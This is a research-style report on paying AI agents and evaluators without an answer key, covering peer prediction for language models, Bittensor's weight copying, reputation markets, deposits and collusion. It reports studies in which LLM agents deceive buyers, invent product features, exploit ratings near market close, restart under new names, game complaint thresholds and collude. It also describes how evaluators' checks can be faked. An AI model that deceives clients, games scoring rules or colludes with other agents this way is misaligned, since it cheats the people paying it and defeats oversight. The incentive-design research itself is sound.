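The comparison is somewhat unfair to peer prediction. The solo players never saw anyone else's claims, so they had nothing to coordinate on. Telling the truth also took no effort, because each player already knew which sweet they had. Running tests does take effort, and a flat fee gives a tester no reason to do it. The experiment also didn't include Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction, which would have paid nothing for always claiming M&M's. Players could still have gamed it, for instance by all claiming M&M's in odd rounds and gummy bears in even ones.

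Lehmann's review covers more than 25 methods for paying for reports that nobody can check. It calls the evidence that these methods make people more truthful "limited and generally weak", and doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. In most studies of the Bayesian truth serum, researchers told participants only that honesty would maximise their pay. This tests whether participants believe the researchers more than it tests whether the payment rule works.

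One experiment in the review, by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, did explain the payments fully, and its results are somewhat encouraging. Participants could do extra work to learn more before answering. Those who bet on how others would answer did more of this work than those on flat pay, but less than those paid for answers the experimenters could verify. Lehmann concludes that no method is fully resistant to collusion.

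### Peer prediction for language models

A language model doesn't have to understand a payment rule to respond to it, because training can reinforce whatever scores well. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction both to evaluate models and to train them. Several models answer the same question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely each answer is. One model's score for helping to predict another's answer is

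score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

If reading the first answer makes the second twice as likely, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The expert repeats this for every pair of answers. The formula resembles the influence score in Dr. MAMR, the method for training a planner and a reasoner. But here the second model writes its answer without seeing the first answer, so the first model can't score well just by telling the second what to write.

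In theory, honesty is the highest-reward equilibrium if all the models and the expert start with the same beliefs about which answers are likely. For cases where their beliefs differ, Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version that requires many models and experts drawn from the same population.

In the training test, Llama 3.1 8B was first fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. It was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The expert was SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

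Qiu and colleagues also compared peer prediction with direct grading by the same models. The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with whether answers were correct. The models answering the questions had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---:|---:|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
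| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than direct grading with the three smallest models but worse with the three largest. With the 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to receive lower peer-prediction scores. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can work out much of the answer itself, so it learns little from another model's answer. These correlations between score and correctness are all low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong. When they averaged scores by subject, the correlation with accuracy was 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but −0.56 in general knowledge.

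A separate test measured how often an honest version of a model outscored one instructed to deceive. The rate ranged from 44% to 81% depending on the pairing, compared with 50% by chance. The best result came from pairing a 7-billion-parameter expert with 1.5-billion-parameter models, so a smaller expert isn't always better. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by trying several on questions with known answers, so a client would still need a small answer key.

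The theory covers only a model that deceives alone. In a first look at collusion, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and told one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies generally scored higher, although the results were mixed with three deceivers. Even then, a deceiver tended to raise its own score by switching to honesty. These deceivers had similar instructions but didn't agree on a plan, and models that coordinated their answers could be harder to catch.

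### When the raters are copies

Two testers that run on the same model may make the same mistakes without colluding. Dasgupta and Ghosh's score counts these matching mistakes as evidence of good work. The table uses the code files again, on the assumption that copies of a model always give identical answers.

| Pair of testers | Same item | Different items | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two independent testers, both 90% accurate | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
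| Two copies, both 90% accurate | 1.00 | 0.615 | 0.385 |
| Two copies, both 60% accurate | 1.00 | 0.507 | 0.493 |
| An independent tester, 90% accurate, with a copy, 60% accurate | 0.58 | 0.529 | 0.051 |

The bad copies earn more than the good ones because they call more good files faulty, so their reports on different files agree less often. Their shared mistakes have the same effect as the file names. A more accurate tester that joins a group of bad copies earns about a tenth as much as they do, and training on this score would push it towards making the same mistakes.

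Real copies don't always give identical answers, but even different models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so using more accurate models as testers won't necessarily make the testers more independent.

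A client that knows which model the raters might be using can correct for some of this. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction designed to catch crowd workers who paste in a language model's answers. The client has the model label the items too, then calculates a score like Dasgupta and Ghosh's separately for the items the model labelled "good" and those it labelled "faulty". Two workers who copy exactly the answers the client received score zero, because within each group their reports match as often on different items as on the same item.

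Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on real workers' labels, after replacing some workers with simulated cheaters. In a task where workers compared pairs of chatbot answers, a randomly chosen real worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 70% without the correction. In three tasks where workers labelled offensive comments, the correction added only one or two percentage points. Separate answers from the same model remained correlated even within the groups, so the correction didn't remove all the agreement that came from copying.

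The method suits a client who wants human opinions without the model's answers mixed in. If the client has hired copies of the model as testers, the correction also removes credit for their correct answers, and it can't distinguish a copy that ran the tests from one that guessed the results. Spot checks by a trusted evaluator don't have this problem, provided the evaluator isn't another copy.

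## Paying AI evaluators by agreement: the Bittensor network

Bittensor is a network of markets for AI work that pays its evaluators for agreeing with one another. Miners supply the work, such as answers to prompts, and validators score it. Both earn tokens that they can sell. In spring 2026, the network had 128 markets, called subnets, and its main token, TAO, had a total market value of $2.4 billion, according to *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026). (Gaspar owns a business that sells data about the network.)

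Each subnet's owner decides what miners must do and how validators should test it. The network regularly creates new tokens. For years, it gave 41% of them to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the owner. Since October 2026, owners have been able to choose the split within limits, according to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*.

A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the tokens it has locked up. Token holders who don't want to evaluate miners can delegate their tokens to a validator, which uses those tokens to add weight to its scores and keeps a cut of what the tokens earn.

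Many subnets produce work with no answer key, so the network judges validators by comparing the scores they give. Unlike Dasgupta and Ghosh's scoring rule, this method doesn't subtract the agreement that validators could reach without looking at the work.

### How Yuma Consensus sets pay

The method, which Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out in full, has five steps.

1. Each validator divides a total weight of 1 among the miners.
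2. For each miner, the software finds the highest weight that validators with at least half the stake met or exceeded. This is the benchmark.
3. The software cuts every weight above the benchmark down to the benchmark.
4. It multiplies each remaining weight by the validator's stake, adds up the results for each miner, and pays miners in proportion to their totals.
5. It gives each validator a bond in each miner, equal to the validator's share of that miner's total. The more a miner earns, the more its bondholders earn.

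Suppose validators A, B and C score two miners, X and Y. The last column shows each validator's share of the total validator pay if none of them changed their weights.

| Validator | Stake | Weight on X | Weight on Y | Share of pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 48.5% |
| B | 35% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 42.4% |
| C | 25% | 0.9, cut to 0.2 | 0.1 | 9.1% |

Only 25% of the stake supports a weight above 0.2 for X, so the software cuts C's 0.9 to 0.2. This lowers X's share of the miners' pay from 37.5% to 24%. C loses most of its own pay because it holds only 4% of the bonds in Y, the miner that earns the most.

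The software can't distinguish a dishonest C from one that is simply the first to notice that X has improved, so C earns 9.1% in both cases until the others change their scores.

If C held 51% of the stake, its weights would become the benchmarks. X would then receive 85% of the miners' pay, and C would receive 78% of the validators' pay.

A dishonest coalition may be able to start with a minority of the stake and gain a majority by adding its rewards to its stake. In Bittensor's simulations of networks with 512 participants, a coalition overrated its own miners. When honest validators' weights varied widely, a coalition with 40% of the stake could eventually gain a majority if its miners supplied at least 30% of the useful work. Honest validators could prevent this more easily when they agreed closely with one another.

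### Why copying pays

Validators' weights are public, which makes weight copying possible. A validator can skip the testing, work out the benchmarks from everyone else's weights and submit those as its own weights. If C copied A and B in the example, its share of the pay would rise from 9.1% to 25%.

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the Opentensor Foundation, which developed the network, proves that a validator earns the most in a single round by reporting the benchmarks. Raising a weight towards the benchmark increases the validator's bond, and the software cuts any excess above the benchmark. The proof assumes that one validator's report doesn't change what the miners earn.

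An honest validator's own judgement will usually differ a little from the benchmark. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that a copier can therefore earn more per token than any honest validator. The copier also avoids the cost of testing. According to Taostats' *Weight Copying*, new validators have a further reason to copy because they need good returns to attract delegated tokens.

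Copying can also keep the benchmarks from changing, as long as copiers hold a majority of the stake and submit the old benchmarks. Suppose copiers hold 60% of the stake and keep submitting 0.2 for X and 0.8 for Y. X then improves until both miners deserve 0.5, and the honest validators, with the other 40% of the stake, report this. The benchmark for X stays at 0.2 because only 40% of the stake supports anything higher. The honest validators receive only 32% of the validators' pay.

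### Hiding the weights until they are old

The network's main defence against weight copying is commit-reveal, which hides each validator's weights for a set time before publishing and using them, so a copier can see only old weights.

This makes copying unprofitable only if the correct weights change often enough. The proof in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* uses a case in which they switch at random between two sets, so the copier is out of date half the time. If the copier loses 10 points whenever it is out of date, it loses an average of 5 points per round, and honest evaluation is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the copier were out of date in only one round in twenty, it would lose an average of half a point per round, and few validators could evaluate honestly for less than that.

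Opentensor tested the defence on weights from 30 subnets in May 2024. It added a simulated copier with 5% of the stake and compared the copier's earnings per token with the median validator's. The table shows how long the network would have had to hide the weights before the copier earned less.

| Delay needed | Subnets |
|---|---:|
| About 1 hour | 5 |
| 4 to 11 hours | 9 |
| 13 to 23 hours | 6 |
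| No delay tested was enough | 10 |

A copier may keep copying even if it earns less than the median validator. If it doesn't want to evaluate miners, it could delegate its tokens instead, but the validator it chose would by default keep 18% of the earnings. Copying is therefore better than delegating as long as it earns more than 82% of what an honest validator earns. The simulated copier earned more than that in all 30 subnets.

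The comparison also leaves out the cost of honest evaluation. In five subnets, a long enough delay reduced the copier's earnings to about 95% of the median. Honest work would pay better there only if evaluation cost less than about 5% of the median validator's earnings. The median may also include real copiers, whose weights the simulation didn't delay, which could make the defence look stronger than it is.

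*Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor* (Liu, Yu and Steeves) reports that, in the same period, hiding the weights lowered the copier's relative earnings by 0% to 11%, depending on the subnet.

In earlier versions of commit-reveal, validators published their own weights when the delay ended. A validator could see the others' weights first and withhold its own if publishing them would lower its score. The current version encrypts the weights, and the network decrypts them automatically, according to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*. The default delay is one round, or about 72 minutes, and owners can set it to as many as 100 rounds, according to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period*.

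Long delays harm new miners because their good work takes longer to earn anything. The network removes miners with low scores after a grace period, so an owner who lengthens the delay also has to lengthen the grace period. Otherwise, a new miner could lose its place before its first scores count.

### Penalising late agreement

Opentensor also tried to make late agreement less profitable with a rule called liquid alpha. Normally, every bond moves towards its new value at the same speed. Under liquid alpha, bonds grow faster in low-rated miners than in high-rated ones, so a validator that backs a miner before its rating rises can build up a larger bond than one that copies the high rating later.

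*Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) tested this in a simulation with two honest validators and a copier that was five rounds behind. When one miner's correct weight rose from 0 to 0.5, liquid alpha cut the copier's share of the validators' pay in the fifth round from 0.71% to 0.53%, a fall of about a quarter (33% according to the paper). When the weight rose by only 0.1, the fall was 6%, and from the eighth round on the copier lost less to the honest validator with liquid alpha than without it.

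On real weights from three days in May 2024, liquid alpha shortened the delay needed to make copying less profitable than honest work in eight subnets. In two of them, the delay fell from 15 rounds to 7. But these results use the setting that worked best for each subnet on the same three days of data, so the benefit might be smaller in practice. The paper also leaves out the subnets where neither defence was enough.

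Liquid alpha is optional and works only if the subnet also uses Yuma3, a newer way of calculating bonds, according to Bittensor's *liquid_alpha_enabled*. Yuma3 can itself reduce the pay of a validator that disagrees with others. In a simplified example from Bittensor's *yuma3_enabled*, a validator with 20% of the stake disagrees with one that has 80%. The smaller validator gets 20% of the pay under the older calculation and 14.3% under Yuma3.

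Both defences still pay for agreement but try to make it harder to fake. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* also suggests, as future work, giving validators occasional test items with known answers. If one item in 50 were a test, the penalty for failing it would have to be roughly 50 times the gain from cheating on one item. For subnets where nobody can ever verify quality, the paper recommends peer prediction instead of commit-reveal.

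*Proof of Weights* (HudsonGraeme, 2024) proposes that validators supply a cryptographic proof that they ran the subnet's scoring program. The network could then check the work directly instead of inferring it from agreement, but the proof wouldn't help if the program itself scored miners badly.

### Does better work earn more?

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 6.66 million daily records of stakes and rewards, covering 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. They calculated correlations separately for each subnet, and the table shows the typical range of these correlations.

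| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |

Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards stake much more than quality. Both work for FLock.io, a firm with its own AI network, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

Lui and Sun's measure of performance is also a measure of agreement. For validators, it is how closely their weights match the benchmarks, so a validator that copied the benchmarks exactly would get a perfect score. They suggest basing more of validators' pay on this measure, partly to discourage copying, but that would probably encourage it. For miners, the measure reflects how far validators agree about a miner, which isn't the same as the quality of the miner's work.

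The strong link between validators' stake and reward is expected, because Yuma Consensus pays validators in proportion to stake when they all agree. The link for miners is harder to explain, since the formula for their pay doesn't include their own stake. Lui and Sun think stake raises miners' rewards, but successful miners may instead keep more of their rewards as stake.

The study's evidence on control is more worrying. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake, enough to set the benchmarks. That figure partly reflects the large number of miners, who need little stake. But even among validators, the top 1% of wallets held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. One person can also own several wallets, so control may be more concentrated than these figures suggest.

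Lui and Sun's data end the day before a major rule change in February 2025, which gave each subnet its own token. Investors' demand for these tokens has since affected how much the network pays each subnet. Lui and Sun expected the rule change to affect how concentrated stake is, so their figures may not describe the network today.

### Copying in 2026

In a guide updated in August 2026, Bittensor warns that copying "will still be successful" where miners' performance is very stable. It advises subnet owners to demand continuous improvement from miners, so that old weights go out of date. That may suit a subnet that trains models, but a subnet that stores files may have little to improve once its miners are reliable.

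Some subnets don't use commit-reveal. In March 2026, a developer commenting on HudsonGraeme's proposal wrote that some still couldn't. The August guide lists it as off by default, but Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* lists it as on by default for new subnets.

Some evidence suggests that copiers no longer earn more than other validators. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reports that TrustedStake, a firm that manages delegated tokens, described the gap in returns between the two groups as "now negligible". TrustedStake was advertising a service that avoids copiers, and it credited the small gap partly to its own system. Even if the gap is zero, a copier still saves the cost of testing. None of these sources gives the number of validators that copy, so copying may or may not have become rarer.

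In many subnets, the validators' scores had little effect on anyone's pay. Gaspar reports that on 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of their miners' rewards. From November 2025, the network gave more new tokens to subnets that attracted more money from investors. Miners who sell their rewards take money out, so an owner could increase the subnet's share by paying miners less. Some owners also spent their revenue buying their own subnet's tokens. In July 2026, the network announced a new formula based on token prices.

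Bittensor is also planning an optional replacement for Yuma Consensus called Null Consensus. The short description in Bittensor's release notes suggests that validators would earn in proportion to their stake, and that the validator with the largest stake would decide what miners earn. Validators would gain nothing by copying one another, but most would lose nothing by ignoring the miners, except perhaps through a fall in the value of the subnet's token.

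## Using reputation to pay hired agents

A client who can't measure what an agent contributes to one job can look at the results of the agent's earlier jobs. The market keeps a record for each agent, usually an average rating, and agents with better records get more work or higher prices. The payment for a single job then doesn't have to match the agent's contribution accurately, because an agent that works badly loses income later.

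A record takes time to become informative. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its jobs has a 35% chance of starting with ten successes in a row, and an agent that succeeds on 80% has an 11% chance. A record can also be misleading if the ratings behind it assign credit wrongly. If clients rate every member of a team by the finished work, a tester that never runs the tests can earn a good record by working with careful coders.

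### When cheating pays

An agent can also build a good record to exploit it. Suppose a tester with a good reputation takes payment in advance for a large set of tests. If it skips them, it gains 50 points, but the client leaves a bad rating that lowers the tester's profit by 10 points on each later job. That rating loses the tester 200 points if twenty jobs remain, but only 40 if four remain. The tester therefore profits from cheating when fewer than five jobs remain.

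If clients know when the tester will leave, they have reason not to trust it on its last jobs. A good reputation then earns the tester nothing extra on those jobs, so it has less to lose by cheating just before them, and the same argument applies to each earlier job in turn. Keeping the end date uncertain avoids this problem. If the chance of another job is always p, the tester can expect p/(1 − p) more jobs, which is at least five when p is at least 5/6 (about 83%).

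### What sellers planned to do

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated an online shop with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. They ran the simulation five times, for ten rounds each. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A poor one cost $2 and sold for $3, unless the seller advertised it as good and charged $8. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and could then rate the seller.

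In every round, the experimenters asked each seller about five ways to exploit the rating system. The table shows how often sellers chose the exploit over the honest alternative.

| Plan | Share of answers |
|---|---:|
| Sell poor products in the final round | 100% |
| Drop a name with bad ratings and start again | 63% |
| Cheat at the start, before any ratings exist | 43% |
| Cut prices to build up a good rating quickly, perhaps to exploit it later | 23% |
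| Cheat while new ratings are not yet visible | 16% |

These figures measure intent rather than behaviour. For the first question, sellers had to imagine that the market was about to close and delete their reputations. For the second, they were told that they already had many bad reviews for fraud. The 23% is especially hard to interpret because sellers in this market couldn't set their own prices.

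The sellers cheated in practice, though less than the first row suggests. About 26% of their listings were poor products advertised as good. They also restarted with a clean record about 11 times per run, or roughly once per seller.

Ratings had no effect on sales, because the buyers had enough money to buy everything and did. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated in every round, earning $54 from nine poor products instead of $16 from four good ones. The sellers were therefore more honest than was profitable, possibly because their instructions suggested that a higher rating might attract buyers. The experiment can't show how well ratings work when a bad rating costs the seller money.

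### Clients can cheat too

A client can gain by calling good work bad and refusing to pay for it. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulated a labour market in which every agent could be both a client and a worker. The market had 25 agents running on five different models and lasted 24 rounds. The main experiment was repeated ten times.

In each round, agents posted batches of work such as data analysis and document editing, and others submitted sealed bids. The client chose a worker by price, proposal and track record. The worker was guaranteed half of its bid, and the client decided how much of the other half to pay after inspecting the work. The market recorded how generously each agent had paid as a client and how much of its bids it had received as a worker.

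Clients underpaid for 14% of adequate work, meaning work that scored at least 0.5 out of 1 on a test the client couldn't see. Some of this may have been honest error, since clients were bad at judging mediocre work. For work that scored between 0 and 0.5, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Telling the agents to be honest or collaborative didn't consistently reduce the problem.

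Trade was still worthwhile, as the value of the work minus computing costs was 1.58 times as high per completed task as when agents did their own tasks. Agents that paid more generously also tended to end up richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Liu and colleagues infer that the market eventually sidelines agents that pay poorly, but richer agents may have paid more because they were richer, or some models may have been better at both earning and paying.

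Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. In a harsher version, it replaced three agents every three rounds, and both the quality of work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. One reason may be that, as in the tester example, an agent that expects few future jobs has little to gain from a good reputation. But faster turnover also breaks up working relationships, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

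### When buyers ignore the record

A bad record deters cheating only if the agent gets less work because of it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) found that customers often kept hiring experts who cheated them. Each market had four experts and four customers, all running on GPT-5.1, and lasted 16 rounds. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets under each set of rules.

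Each customer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. The customer gained 10 if the treatment worked and had to pay the expert even if it didn't.

Experts with no stated goal and experts told to maximise their own earnings chose the cheap treatment for 87% to 100% of big problems, depending on the rules. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same rules, people did so in 36% to 73% of cases.

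In some markets, customers could recognise the experts they had hired before. For experts with no stated goal, this lowered the rate of inadequate treatment from nearly 100% to 87%, and the market's total income rose from $234 to $322. For self-interested experts, the rate stayed at 100%, and the customers' total income fell from $160 to $55. Customers mostly looked for low prices and did little to punish experts who had failed them.

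Instructions made a much larger difference. Experts instructed to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer gave inadequate treatment in fewer than 5% of cases. But a client can't choose the instructions of somebody else's agent. Liability, a rule that obliges experts to solve the customer's problem, removed inadequate treatment by definition. Erlei and Meub tested it in single-round markets, and every customer took part. Enforcing such a rule in a real market would require somebody who could establish whether the expert had solved the problem.

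Speed can also matter more than a good record. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) simulated a market where some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others answered for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality. A business in such a market may earn more by answering sooner than by improving its work.

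### What one bad job costs

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, had eight language models and two simple programs compete for 16 jobs a round over 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could either bid for work or train to improve a skill. Apart from some randomness, the platform ranked bids by

reputation^0.6 × (client's budget / price)^0.4

Under this rule, a low price can make up for a weaker record. GPT-OSS-120B won the most work (15.0%), with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly better reputation (3.36 stars out of five, compared with 3.34), but its winning bids averaged 73% of the budget and it won 10.9% of the work.

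The rule for updating reputations can be used to estimate roughly what one bad job would cost an agent. In one of the paper's settings, each new job reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 15%. Suppose an agent has always scored 0.9 out of 1 in a market where the average is 0.5, and then delivers nothing. Its reputation falls from about 0.85 to 0.73, so it must cut its next price by about 20% to stay equally attractive. The cuts get smaller as its record recovers, and over many jobs they add up to about 1.4 times the price of one job.

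Under a flat fee, the agent also receives full payment for the job it didn't do. If doing the work would have cost 60% of the price, the agent earns more by cheating when three or fewer jobs remain.

Chiu and colleagues also tested paying agents in proportion to the quality of each job. Across variations of the market, this raised clients' average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the paper's scale, and the agents usually trained more. But the platform must measure the quality of every job, which clients rely on reputation to avoid. The simulation also leaves out fake ratings, so it can't show how easily agents could inflate their records.

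### Penalties based on complaints

If nobody can check the work, a platform may have only complaints to go on. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation and tested it on language models that wrote product listings and often invented features. In their simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so the platform ignores complaints up to a rate of 7.5%. Above that, the seller's rating, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by

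c × (1 + 3.6 × rating) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

where c sets the overall severity. The middle factor makes the penalty 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with a rating of zero. It compensates for an assumption that buyers are less likely to question the claims of a seller they trust. The platform can't verify this assumption from complaints alone.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a penalty that counted every complaint. Small sellers may be less safe, because an honest seller with 20 buyers has a 26% chance of receiving at least two mistaken complaints, which puts it above the threshold. A rival with many fake buyer accounts could also push such a seller over the threshold.

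A seller that knows the threshold can try to cheat just below it. Yang and colleagues calculate that a seller doing this perfectly would mislead about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. When they told language models to try it, the models invented too many features and lost their good ratings.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of dishonest sellers. On its own, it barely changed how much the sellers lied. They lied less only when the software also added a note, after their rating fell, prompting them to reconsider what might have caused the drop. When the software kept this note in memory, the share of invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. The owner of a hired agent could leave such a note out. An agent trained on its own income might learn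 to respond to the penalty without a note, but the experiment included no training.

### Starting again under a new name

A bad rating does little harm to an agent that can abandon its name. Suppose the tester can register a new name for free and, after three jobs, earn as much as it did before. Cheating then costs the tester only 30 points, so cheating is profitable even if a hundred jobs remain. To prevent this, the market could charge at least 20 points for a new name, make newcomers wait longer for well-paid work, or tie each name to a verified owner.

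The market also needs a rule for how much to trust newcomers. In Chiu and colleagues' simulation, a newcomer starts with the average reputation for its type of work. This helps honest newcomers, but any agent with a below-average reputation would gain by rejoining under a new name.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse this choice mathematically. In their model, an agent with a better and longer record handles more of its clients' money. It can earn a fee on that money in each period, or steal part of it and start again with almost no reputation. A better record therefore gives the agent more future income to protect, but also more to steal. If reputations change slowly and the agent has posted no deposit, extra business makes stealing more tempting when

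θ × (1 − β) > f

Here θ is the share of the money it can steal, f is its fee, and β is how much it values income in the next period relative to income now.

In the paper's main example, an agent entrusted with $100 can steal 70% of it ($70) once or earn a 6% fee ($6) each period. If β is 0.95, the stream of fees is worth 6/0.05 = $120, so extra business gives the agent more reason to stay honest. If β is 0.90, the fees are worth only $60, and each additional client makes stealing more attractive. The top-rated agents in a market therefore aren't necessarily the safest.

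Gatta and colleagues prove that forcing an agent with a well-established record to start afresh after cheating deters cheating at least as well as letting it keep its damaged name. A single bad rating removes only part of a long record, while a restart removes nearly all of it. The proof assumes that any given reputation is worth the same under both policies, but their numerical solutions, which drop this assumption, generally give the same result.

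An agent will voluntarily restart under a new name only if that name is worth more to it than its old one. A market can limit the damage by expelling proven cheats and giving new names little trust, although honest newcomers then have to earn trust too.

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent a lasting public identifier to which clients can attach ratings. But the standard doesn't necessarily connect that identifier to a known person or company, so an owner can abandon one identifier and register another.

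### Deposits and escrow

A deposit can deter cheating even on an agent's last job, because the agent loses money whether or not it plans to use its name again. Lei and colleagues tested this by letting sellers attach an $8 deposit to the claim that a product was good. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. A seller who made a false claim earned $6 if the buyer didn't challenge it and lost $2 if the buyer did. An honest sale of a good product earned $4, so honest sellers earned more than dishonest ones if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims.

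With deposits available, the number of poor products sold as good fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, although total sales rose from 357 to 462. Deposits were less effective when sellers received a message that their competitors had cut prices. Sellers then sold 8.0 poor products as good per run with deposits available and 9.8 without. Deposits were also optional, and since buyers bought everything, a dishonest seller could sell without one.

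The tester gains 50 points by cheating. The table shows what it would lose under different protections, assuming that the client always detects the cheating and that the tester would need three jobs to catch up under a new name.

| Protection | Loss with 20 jobs left | Loss on the last job |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ratings, with a name it can't change | 200 | 0 |
| Ratings, with free new names | 30 | 0 |
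| Free new names and a deposit of 25 | 55 | 25 |
| Free new names and a deposit of 60 | 90 | 60 |

Only the larger deposit deters cheating on the last job. If the client detects cheating half the time, the agent's average loss from cheating halves, and only the permanent name with 20 jobs left still deters it.

Deposits may need to be large. In Gatta and colleagues' example, the agent holds $100 of clients' money and a new identity costs $5. If the agent ignores the future, the deposit has to be $59, since stealing then earns $70 − $59 − $5 = $6, the same as the honest fee. An agent that values its future fees needs a smaller deposit.

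An honest agent bears the cost of tying up its deposit in every period, while a cheat forfeits the deposit only once. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can make cheating relatively more attractive to an agent with a lot of business. Under the paper's assumptions, a larger deposit never turns an honest agent into a cheat when reputations change very slowly. However, those assumptions exclude cases where the cost of tying up the deposit consumes the agent's whole fee.

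With escrow, a third party instead holds the client's money until an evaluator approves the work, so the agent can't take the money and disappear. ERC-8183, another proposed Ethereum standard, describes how to automate this. But the evaluator may misjudge the work or take a bribe, and paying evaluators to agree with each other creates its own problems, as Bittensor shows. The payment rule in *Diagon* needs no outside evaluator. A dishonest client can withhold only half the price, but a worker that delivers nothing still keeps the other half.

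### Evidence from live markets

The results for markets made up entirely of AI agents come from simulations and mathematical models, not from live markets. Such markets exist, and Chiu and colleagues cite several websites for hiring agents, including ClawGig and ClawTasks, but their experiments don't use trades from them. Liu and colleagues call testing with real platforms and users an important next step.

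An experiment by Mehta and colleagues, which Lei and colleagues set out to reproduce, comes a little closer because it paired language-model sellers with human buyers. The sellers advertised deceptively when ratings were the only check on them, and deposits reduced the deception.

The real-world evidence that Lei and colleagues cite concerns human sellers. In a 2010 study of eBay, Cabral and Hortaçsu found that negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. This fits the prediction that people exploit a good reputation when they have few future sales to lose. But some sellers may have left because their business was already failing, and their service could have got worse without any plan to cheat.

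## Limiting collusion between agents

A credit rule can prevent any single agent from raising its own pay and still fail when two agents work together. Suppose a reviewer joins the planner, the coder and the tester. Each of the four divides 100 points among the other three, and the client pays them in proportion to the points they receive. If every agent splits its points equally, each gets 25% of the pay. If the coder and the tester instead give each other all their points while the other two still split theirs equally, the coder and the tester each receive 100 points from their partner and 33.3 from each of the other two agents, which earns them 41.7% of the pay each. The planner and the reviewer get 8.3% each.

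This scheme is impartial in de Clippel and colleagues' sense, since no agent's report affects its own total. But the coder and tester can still affect each other's totals through their reports, so they could trade favorable reports.

### Keeping a promise to a stranger

Most research on such trades concerns computer science conferences, where authors also review one another's papers. Reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, and strangers now recruit each other on social media to bid on each other's papers and score them highly. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) analyses when such a deal can last.

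Giving the partner a false mark earns an agent nothing directly, because its own benefit comes from the partner's separate decision. If a false mark takes any effort or carries any risk of a penalty, both agents do best to break a one-off promise. Both can foresee this, so they never make the deal. If they expect to meet again and stop cooperating with anyone who cheats them, the deal can last when

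weight on the next job ≥ (expected penalty + effort) / value of the partner's false mark

The weight is how much the next job matters relative to this one, including the chance that the two agents will meet again. (The full formula also includes the cost of bidding, which doesn't arise when everyone marks everyone.)

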